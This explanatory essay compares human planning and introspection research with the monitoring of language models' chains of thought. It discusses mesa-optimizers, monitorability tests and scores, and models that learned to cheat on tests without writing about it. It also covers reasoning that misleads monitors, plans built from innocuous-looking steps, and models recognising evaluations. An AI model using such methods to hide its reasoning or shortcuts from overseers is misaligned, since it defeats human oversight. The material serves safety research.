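Imitating long solutions made the match with people worse, which counts against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. The ordinary models come most of the way to DeepSeek-R1's figure without its training, so reinforcement learning may have added only a little, and the evidence for that addition comes from a single model. Hu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the match emerges from reinforcement learning.

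Hu and colleagues also link the drop to the imitators writing about 2.44 times as much regardless of difficulty. That can't be the whole explanation, because they calculated the correlations from the logarithms of the lengths. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The imitators must also have changed which problems got the longer answers.

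Some of the likeness may come from the problems themselves, rather than from human text or a shared way of thinking. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two for anything that adds them one at a time, including a pocket calculator. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that a difference in chain-of-thought length, like a difference in response time, needn't reflect a difference in the mental process a researcher has in mind. De Varda and colleagues have replied to critics that they claim a similarity in what problems demand of people and models, not in the mechanism that solves them.

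### Different limits and different costs

People and models also externalize steps for different reasons. Brain signals can pass through the same circuits repeatedly, so a person with more time can take more silent steps. Children who calculate with imaginary beads do this, and so, presumably, do people with severe aphasia who can still plan. Someone without paper may need ten more minutes to plan a route, but can use that time to think. An ordinary transformer that has to answer at once can't use extra time, because its layers run only once per token.

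The two limits therefore matter on different problems. A person who hears 64 swaps of five cups read out slowly needs to remember only five letters at a time, so a longer list mostly requires more patience. For a model that can't write, the length of the list is the main difficulty. The apartment task has few dependent steps but 320 facts, which are hard for a person to remember but easy to handle for a model that can look back at the prompt.

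People and models also differ in how much work an unwritten step adds. A person spends time and effort on every step, whether in her head or on paper, while a standard model's computation depends mainly on how many tokens it writes. Suppose a plan has 12 dependent steps and the model writes 20 tokens for each, which takes 240 passes, one per token. If it can do three steps for each result it writes down, it writes only four results, in 80 passes. The eight steps it no longer writes add no computation, whereas a person who stopped writing them down would still have to do them in her head.

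Making computation more expensive therefore leads a standard model to reason more within its layers and less in text, as far as its depth allows. The closest human comparison is O'Hara and Payne's finding that people plan more mentally when each move takes more typing. A standard model needs to write out some of its reasoning because its depth is limited, but the cost of tokens limits how much it writes. People don't face the same two pressures, because they can repeat steps of reasoning in their heads and sometimes find it quicker to act than to imagine, as Tetris players do.

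### Does human planning show that penalties can't prevent mesa-optimizers?

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using people as one illustration. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced people who plan in pursuit of other goals and often use contraception.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training tends to favor compact policies, and that a search procedure can be more compact than a separate response for every situation. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because a system that searches repeats the work at every decision. The hope that penalties on computation would prevent mesa-optimizers depends on this second pressure being the stronger one. The argument from human planning against that hope goes as follows:

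1. Evolution penalized computation in brains, because thinking takes time and energy.
2. People evolved under that penalty and still plan.
3. They plan for goals that differ from what evolution selected for.
4. So a penalty on computation doesn't guarantee that a trained system won't be a mesa-optimizer.

The conclusion follows if evolution's penalty was similar enough to the penalties used in training, but in some respects it wasn't. Hard thinking uses little extra energy, so once people had large brains, there was little evolutionary pressure to save energy by planning less. The time planning took mattered more, for example when a predator was near. A training penalty could be much heavier than either of these pressures, and planning may have survived in people because the pressure against it was mild.

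The human genome also has less room than a large language model to store responses directly. It has about 3.1 billion letters, or 6.2 billion bits. Gemma 3 27B, at 16 bits for each of its 27 billion parameters, has about 70 times as many. The genome is too small to specify what to do in every situation a person might meet, so humans evolved brains that learn and plan. People can cache responses during their lives, but they have only their own experience to learn from.

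People are also an unusual example. Most animals plan much less than people do, though they too evolved under pressure to limit computation. The human case shows that planning can survive this pressure, but not that it usually will.

The best reply is that developers want systems that can handle unfamiliar problems, where planning is most useful. Suppose planning adds 0.1 points on each of 90 familiar tasks and 5 points on each of 10 unfamiliar ones. With a penalty of 2 points per plan, the system does best to plan only on the unfamiliar tasks. A penalty above 5 points would stop it planning altogether, but it would then score 50 points lower in total on those ten tasks. A moderate penalty makes planning rarer without removing the ability to plan, and a system that plans only occasionally could still be dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

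Someone who favors penalties can answer that developers don't have to build such general systems. For a system that does only the 90 familiar tasks, a penalty of 0.2 points removes planning and loses 9 points in total. That is a good answer for narrow systems. In a general-purpose language model, penalties have a further problem. A penalty on tokens doesn't affect any search that fits inside a forward pass, so developers would have to detect that search inside the network and penalize it there.

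Penalizing computation might even give a model a worse goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a baby whose only goal was to leave descendants would have to work out how a stubbed toe affected its chances of having any. Working out how to avoid pain is much quicker. Such a penalty could likewise favor a simple substitute for the intended goal that works in training but fails elsewhere.

The argument from human planning therefore refutes the claim that costly computation rules out mesa-optimizers. It does little to help estimate how likely they are, and premise 3 needs separate support for AI. A language model that works through a user's errands is planning, but its only goal may be the one the user gave it.

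### Surviving is different from becoming visible

A language model may still plan when computation is penalized, but its planning may not be visible. People still plan despite such a penalty, and much of their planning is silent. Whether a model plans in written reasoning or internally depends on what the penalty applies to.

| Penalty on | Likely effect on planning | Likely effect on what the text shows |
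|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | Continues where it is worth the tokens or fits in the layers | Shows fewer steps |
| Layers or loops per token | Continues through more written steps | Shows more steps |
| Number of parameters | Favors a small planner that can be reused | Depends on how deep the smaller model is |
| Total computation | Continues only where the benefit is large enough | Could go either way, since a developer can save on tokens or on layers |

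A token penalty can't remove steps a model needs to write, which is a reason for optimism. But those steps need not include the model's reason for choosing its goal, which is what an observer most wants to see. A model could choose a goal silently, perhaps in only a few steps, and then write out a long and accurate plan for reaching it.

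## What do people's reports of their own thinking reveal?

Psychologists often study planning by having people think aloud, as Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth's errand planners and de Groot's chess players did. The method works only if people say what they are thinking and if talking doesn't change it. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out when both conditions should hold, and Ericsson and Simon developed their account in a book revised in 1993.

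### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon assume that people can report what is in working memory at the time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might hold the 7 and the 45, then a 3 to carry, then 315, then 765, and she can say each as it comes up. If a thought is already in words, saying it aloud should take almost no extra effort. If it is an image, such as a street corner, she has to find words for it, which may slow her down but shouldn't change what she does next.

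Asking people to explain their thoughts can change how they think. If an experimenter asks someone why she started with the 7, she has to come up with a reason, and she may not have been thinking of one. Looking for it brings new information into working memory, which can change her next step. Ericsson and Simon therefore expect thinking to stay the same only when people say what is on their minds without explaining or justifying it.

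Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded people thinking aloud about a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5.

One man began with the two Ds on the right, which make ten, so T is 0 and he carried 1. Two Ls plus the carried 1 make R, so R must be odd. He then moved to the far left column, where 5 plus G makes R, and concluded that G must be even. Then he noticed that a 1 might carry over from the next column, and decided to forget about it for a while.

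G is 1, because a 1 carries over. The man took G to be even, but the record shows that he had noticed the carry and put off dealing with it. Without the record, he might seem to have overlooked it. The record doesn't show how he knew that 5 and 5 make 10, presumably because he remembered it in one step and had no intermediate result to report.

Newell and Simon also compared seven people who thought aloud with 64 who worked silently as they tried to prove two statements in logic. Both groups explored much the same steps, including the same dead ends, and succeeded about equally often. The think-aloud group was small, and other researchers had tested the silent group, but the comparison covers how people searched as well as whether they succeeded.

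In 2011 Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, although people who thought aloud tended to take longer. This average alone can't show that their thinking was unchanged, because people can get the same score by different methods. But this result and the logic proofs together make it unlikely that the errand planners jumped around in their plans just because they were talking.

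Experiments on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, that Ericsson published in 1975 seem to be an exception. People who thought aloud made more moves on the first few puzzles than people who worked silently, which could mean that talking made them plan less. But the silent group typed their moves into a computer, while the others told the experimenter which tile to move. Typing moves made people plan more in O'Hara and Payne's experiments, so typing may explain the difference.

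### Explaining and describing

Asking people to explain their moves can improve their planning. In 1962 Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith had some people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi. These people solved the puzzles in fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found the same benefit when people gave the reasons silently to themselves. So the improvement came from having to find reasons, whether or not people said them aloud.

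This helps the person solving the puzzle, but it gives a researcher a record of planning that might not otherwise have happened. Peter Smagorinsky has argued more generally that putting a thought into speech develops it further. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), a reply to Smagorinsky, contrasts thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thinking. The 2011 analysis supports that contrast, because people who described or explained their thoughts performed better than people who worked silently.

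Talking can also make people do worse, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) studied insight problems, which people often solve by suddenly seeing them differently. For example, if a drawer holds black and brown socks in a ratio of four to five, how many must you take out to be sure of a matching pair? The answer is three, whatever the ratio. When the experimenters interrupted people, those asked to describe their strategies solved fewer insight problems than those who did something unrelated.

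*The ineffability of insight* (Schooler and Melcher, 1995) found this harm only on insight problems, not on problems that people solve analytically. One explanation is that talking draws attention to whatever is easiest to put into words, which in the sock problem could well be the ratio. *Skimming the surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004) gives this explanation for verbal overshadowing in general.

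Ericsson (2002) answers that valid reports come from letting people express their thoughts freely, which is different from having them stop to describe a strategy. But Lane and Schooler report that thinking aloud also disrupted insight in the 1993 experiments. Ball and colleagues found a smaller effect. People who thought aloud had solved as many insight problems as others by the end, but they lagged behind until past the middle of the time allowed. Articulatory suppression, which interferes with inner speech, helped people find the solutions. For problems like these, thinking aloud may slow people down, and the spoken record may also miss the most important step.

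### Plausible but wrong reasons

People are much less reliable when they explain afterwards what caused a choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and when the interviewers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

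In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled the average chance of a related answer, here "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide."

That may have been true for some students. If the word pairs raised the rate from 10 to 20 percent, about half of the students who gave the related answer would have given it anyway. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a cause, but not which students were wrong.

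Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices using general ideas about what usually causes such choices. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking people to rate a job applicant after reading her file, which varied in five details, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The raters' reports of how these details had affected their judgment of her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Observers who hadn't read the file guessed what effect such details would have, and their guesses were very close to the raters' reports, whether those reports were right or wrong.

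Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report must be more accurate than an observer's guess. The test is good, but each of these correlations rests on only five details. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalyzed the experiment in 1978 and concluded that the raters did have some access to their own thinking.

Ericsson and Simon reply that many of these questions asked for something that was never in working memory. A shopper sees the stockings in only one order, so she has no memory of comparing her choice with the one she would have made in a different order.

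The two sides also interpret an older experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When he casually set one swinging, many soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third said his hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who left it out had experienced the solution as arriving all at once. Nisbett and Wilson doubt even the correct reports, because people who had also seen a useless hint credited that one.

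There is less disagreement about the intermediate results of thinking. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can often describe these results, which are most of what someone reading a plan wants to know, but they deny that this amounts to observing the process that produced them.

### Defending a choice they hadn't made

To show that a particular person's explanation of a choice is wrong, a researcher needs to know what that person chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand the person the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

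People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. The figure was no more than 26 percent even when it included everyone who said later that they had noticed something. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. People were no better at noticing the swap when the two faces looked less alike.

The reasons people gave for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some praised a feature that only the swapped face had, so that feature couldn't have influenced the original choice. Others evidently remembered something of their real choice, because they described the face they had originally picked. For example, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, one person said that she smiled.

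According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The effect also extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped samples of jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They detected no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

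These experiments show that people can sincerely give a detailed reason that has nothing to do with their choice, but not how often this happens when nobody has tricked them. Choosing between two strangers' faces also involves few steps, so people may have had little reasoning to remember.

### When people know why they chose

Recent evidence on ordinary choices is more favorable. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the amount of traffic nearby. Afterwards, they reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained people's choices.

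| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| People who correctly reported their whole method of choosing | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for working out the weights accurately. The observers did clearly worse, with average correlations about 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people knew something about their choices that others couldn't infer from seeing those choices. Decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

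About half of the people choosing homes seem to have relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but accuracy remained high when these people were excluded. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had told people beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. The attributes were also on the screen and sensible to care about. The study therefore shows that people can report reasons they had in mind, but it doesn't test whether they would notice an influence like the position of the stockings. Most people failed to describe their whole method, although they did better than the 17 percent expected from guessing.

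A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge in choices between foods. Only 12.9 percent of 471 people named the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, while guessing at random among the nine attributes would be right about 11 percent of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which makes it hard to estimate how much each attribute mattered to them, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

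### Working and commentary

Most of these findings make sense if people report best on slow steps whose results are still in working memory. They report worst on fast processes, which leave few intermediate results, and on reasons they put together afterwards. Morris and colleagues' participants also reported afterwards, but they had known to pay attention and had applied much the same weights a hundred times.

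What the driver writes on her envelope is part of her planning. If someone secretly changed the vet's closing time on it while she was still planning, she might choose a different route. Her explanation to a friend that evening is a commentary on that planning. She might say she went to the vet first because it shut early, which may be true, but she could have said the same if she had gone there first out of habit.

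An externalized plan shows how someone reached a decision only if it was part of the working, not a commentary on it. Thinking aloud meets this condition less directly than the envelope does. People usually do just as well in silence, so they don't need the spoken words, but the words repeat results that they are using for the next step. A commentary can also become part of the working. When people had to give reasons for their moves in the Tower of Hanoi, they used those reasons to choose better moves. The record then shows how they planned while giving reasons, and they might have planned differently otherwise.

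What people say or write while thinking can be part of their reasoning and still leave steps out. Ericsson and Simon report that people tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, so the hardest part of a plan may be the least recorded. People also stop reporting practiced steps as those steps become automatic. A driver planning a route on an envelope may dismiss a road at a glance because it is always jammed at five, and never write it down. A language model's chain of thought can also be incomplete, and researchers use faithfulness tests to find out whether it reflects the reasoning behind the model's answer.

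## Can an overseer read a model's plans in its chain of thought?

A reader can learn a lot from an incomplete plan. Someone who picked up the driver's envelope would know where she was going and in what order, but not why she avoids the road that jams at five. People who oversee language models mostly want this kind of knowledge. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

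That is a looser standard than faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought to reflect what produced the answer. Suppose a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs on its own) writes that it will change the tests so that its broken program passes. If it then changes them, the overseer was warned, even if the sentence didn't capture all of the model's internal computation.

Developers already rely on such warnings. They usually have a second language model, called a monitor, read the agent's chain of thought, its actions or both, and alert people to anything suspicious. According to the November 2026 study by Pachocki, Wang and others, OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

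### Why long plans should be readable

A transformer has to write down some steps of any plan that is too long to work out within its layers, usually in words that a person can follow. An overseer should therefore be able to see part of a long harmful plan before the model acts.

A longer plan also gives the monitor more chances to detect it. Suppose each written step of a bad plan has a 20 percent chance of alerting the monitor. If the steps are independent, a plan with three written steps has a 49 percent chance of alerting it, and a plan with ten has an 89 percent chance. But a model that consistently avoided suspicious wording would lower the chance at every step.

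In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports testing whether a model can disguise reasoning that it has to write out. The company gave Astra mathematics problems that it needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while doing an ordinary programming job. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions always noticed the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning of this sort inside text about something else.

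The result supports the argument, but the test favored the monitor. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easy to recognize in a programming task. The steps of a harmful plan may not look so out of place.

The argument also implies only that some intermediate results will appear in the text, and these need not include the motive. A burglar studying a house might note that the owner walks the dog at seven and that a bus stops outside at 7:40. Anyone could read those notes without learning their purpose. A model that has to write to plan could likewise write only facts that an innocent task would also need. Overseers can therefore more easily catch a plan with a step that is suspicious in itself, such as switching off a safeguard, than a plan made up of ordinary steps.

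### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced 13 tests covering 24 environments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) groups the tests into three kinds.

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behavior changed. They might add a hint to a question and see whether the monitor finds evidence of it in the chain of thought. A process test uses a task with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict something researchers can check independently,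 such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

Process tests come closest to measuring whether a monitor can read a plan, because the monitor has to work out how the model reached its result as well as the result itself. In the other two kinds of test, a monitor can succeed by noticing a single revealing sentence.

The main score, which statisticians write as G-mean², multiplies two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears.

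A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears nothing, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A monitor with a high score may still raise too many false alarms for people to act on. Suppose it catches 90 percent of violations and clears 95 percent of harmless runs, for a score of 0.855. If one run in 1,000 is a violation, 100,000 runs will include 100 violations, and the monitor will catch 90 of them. It will also flag 4,995 harmless runs, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be real. The score measures how much a monitor can learn about a model, but the share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare misbehavior is.

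In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, and easier when they thought for longer. Monitors also benefited more from thinking for longer when they could read the chain. Monitorability was very low, however, on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. This is plausibly because a model can agree with someone without a long calculation, so it doesn't need to write anything down.

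### A smaller model that thinks for longer

OpenAI also trained models of different sizes, the largest with over a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest, and then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. A small model that thought for longer could nearly match the ability of a large one that thought briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor.

Suppose a large model solves 80 percent of a company's tasks with 500 tokens of reasoning each, and a small one solves 78 percent with 5,000 tokens. If each token from the small model takes a fifth of the computation, using the small model doubles the company's computation and lowers accuracy by two percentage points, but gives its monitor ten times as much text to read. OpenAI calls the extra computation and lost accuracy a monitorability tax.

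The comparison has some limitations. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was well off the trend. It tested ability on mathematics, science and coding tasks similar to those used in training. It also left out waiting time, which matters to users when a model generates 5,000 tokens instead of 500.

Overseers can also get more text from a model by questioning it after it has answered. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, while the models could still see their original reasoning. Monitors did better with the extra text, especially when the model had thought only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the model's new chain of thought rather than its reply. OpenAI infers that models are not forthcoming in their answers but reveal more while working them out. It tried only a few kinds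 of question, so this is an early result.

### What models leave out

The best-known evidence that chains of thought are unreliable comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

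The finding resembles Nisbett and Wilson's, in which people left out an influence that the experimenters knew about. A model can leave out a hint because it is concealing it, or because the hint affected the answer without any written reasoning about it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Foxxe Labs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight* repeats the two percentages and takes them to suggest that models routinely hide their reasoning, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports.

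Counting mentions is also a strict test of whether an overseer can learn anything from a chain of thought. Suppose a model works through a chemistry problem, arrives at B, and then answers A without giving a reason. It fails the test because it didn't mention the hint, but an attentive monitor would still notice that the written reasoning doesn't support the answer and could flag it for checking.

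These hints were also easy to use. A model needs no intermediate steps to pick the option that a professor recommends, so the argument from limited depth does not imply that it would write about the recommendation. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found chains of thought to be more faithful when a model needs them to complete the task. In August 2025, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the hints complicated enough that models had to reason about them to use them. The chains of thought then nearly always showed that the models were using the hints.

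Chen and colleagues' percentages describe influences that a model can absorb without writing about them, so they probably underestimate how much of a long plan an overseer can see. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can still make short but important choices, such as whether to follow an instruction, without writing them down.

### When training teaches a model not to mention something

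Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. An overseer who looked for cheating only in the text would have overestimated how well the penalty worked.

For example, suppose a model earns 7 points for doing a programming task properly and 10 for taking a shortcut, such as changing the tests, but loses 4 points if it mentions the shortcut in the text.

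| What the model does | Penalty applies to the text | Penalty applies to the shortcut itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly | 7 | 7 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 6 | 6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 10 | 6 |

A model penalized for writing about a shortcut scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, the model scores highest by doing the task properly, but developers then need a way to detect the shortcut without reading the model's reasoning. If they could always do that, they would have less use for the chain of thought.

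Developers can also influence the chain of thought without grading it. OpenAI points out that limits on length reward models for writing less. Models may also learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-reward answers. In two of its large training runs, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning changed monitorability little, and improved it in the early stages. Those were only two runs, and they came before Astra.

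### Can models control what they write?

The low controllability scores of March 2026 came from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which tested 13 models on a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

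OpenAI welcomed the low scores, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either. But it didn't know why the scores were low, and it recommended repeating the test on new models as an early warning. Six months later the scores had risen sharply. The table shows how often models followed such instructions in tests that OpenAI reported in September.

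| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AISI | – | 48% | 93% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on one test as on the other, so neither score is a general measure of self-control. But Astra did much better than Sol on both.

UK AISI found that control still weakens over longer stretches of reasoning, as we would expect if one slip is enough to fail. If a model succeeds 60.9 percent of the time over 1,000 tokens, and each further 1,000 tokens is an independent test of the same difficulty, it would succeed over 10,000 tokens only 0.7 percent of the time (0.609¹⁰). Real stretches of reasoning aren't independent, but the calculation suggests why long plans may remain readable after short ones no longer are.

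A high score doesn't show that a model would conceal anything for reasons of its own. The tests also measure features such as word choice, and a model might find it easier or harder to leave out a purpose than a word. OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use a model that already had a bad goal and a reason to hide it.

### When written reasoning misleads

Extra text can make a monitor's judgment worse. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports on research suggesting that monitoring can falter when written reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. For example, a monitor might flag an agent for deleting a folder, but if the agent also writes that it is clearing out temporary files, the monitor might accept this without checking what was in the folder.

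This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that monitors do much better when they can read the chain of thought. Both can be true, because OpenAI's finding describes the general pattern across many tests. Reading the chain should help when it contains information that the actions don't, and do harm when the monitor gives too much weight to a reassuring explanation. People face the same problem when they read a colleague's account of a decision.

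One precaution is to have another monitor check only the model's actions, and to alert people when either monitor flags a run. People may then have more false alarms to check. If each monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless runs, the two together could flag as many as 10 percent.

A chain of thought can also become hard to follow without being misleading. UK AISI told OpenAI that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. People can generally still understand its reasoning, and some of the unclear phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. UK AISI also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning gets harder to read late in a long task, when an overseer might most want to follow a plan.

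### UK AISI's assessment in December 2026

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI systems might change, and forecast that it would erode unless somebody intervened. Since then, UK AISI has tracked the properties that make models monitorable when it tests them before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

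The clearest change is in silent reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve, without written working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model UK AISI had previously tested could do this only for problems that take about six minutes. If this measure were comparable with Ward and colleagues' broader one, Astra would already exceed the 25 minutes their trend projected for 2030.

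The 40-minute figure is uncertain because the times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and it comes from competition mathematics, not planning. When UK AISI tested Astra for OpenAI in September, it estimated 30.9 minutes and warned that this might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. Even half that figure would be more than four times Sol's 3.6 minutes in the same test.

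Recent models are also better at keeping content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI has no data on how often they do this in ordinary use. When told to misbehave in tests, newer models got past some monitors more often than older ones.

A model's behavior in a test may not represent its behavior elsewhere. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Researchers could at least see this in its chain of thought. If a model could recognize a test without writing that down, they might assume it would behave just as well outside the test.

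Developers' own reports agree with UK AISI's. Google has said that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, and OpenAI has said the same of Astra. If this decline continues, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehavior. Outside tests, however, when OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with their own records or with the monitoring of internal work, their written reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with it.

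UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it can do harm. The institute considers them most useful when misbehavior is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the trends that make monitoring harder will reverse on their own, and it expects monitors to reliably catch a shrinking range of misbehavior.

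That is a fair reading of the evidence, and it largely agrees with the argument from limited depth. Longer plans are still easier to read than short ones, but the length at which a model has to write its plan down has changed.

### Leaving the written reasoning alone

The simplest way to protect a chain of thought is not to reward or penalize what a model writes in it. OpenAI has committed not to apply such pressure directly to its leading reasoning models. To keep a commitment like this, developers also have to check that no part of the reward accidentally depends on the chain of thought.

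Even if developers avoid putting direct pressure on their models' reasoning, it may become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. Tomek Korbak, who was working at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the drop in that model's monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on its reasoning or changes in its design. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation because several things changed at once between Sol and Astra.

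### Telling outsiders what to expect

Developers could publish each model's opaque serial depth, which measures how much sequential computation can happen between readable steps. Outsiders could then notice a design that allows much more hidden reasoning before anyone had tested it. For Astra, outsiders have only Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4.

Depth only sets an upper limit, though, and a model can get much better at silent reasoning without becoming deeper. Developers would also need to publish how well their models perform without a chain of thought, how well the models can control it, and how much a monitor can learn from it. Korbak and colleagues (2025) warned that monitorability might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper,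 which asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes detailed results, many of them unfavorable.

Outsiders can't read a model's reasoning from published test scores. OpenAI gives users summaries of its models' chains of thought instead of the originals, and UK AISI found that up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing in some long cybersecurity tests. An outside overseer missing that many summaries would have to rely mostly on the agent's actions.

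### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers could also train models to write more useful chains of thought. Bakker and Anwar did this by rewarding reasoning that made a model's output easier to predict. In related work from 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues explain the idea using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose a monitor looks at a programming task and assigns a 50 percent probability that the model cheats, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought moves that probability to either 90 or 10 percent, and the new probability is well calibrated, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text has supplied 0.53 bits of information. If the model writes the same text whether or not it cheats, the text supplies no information.

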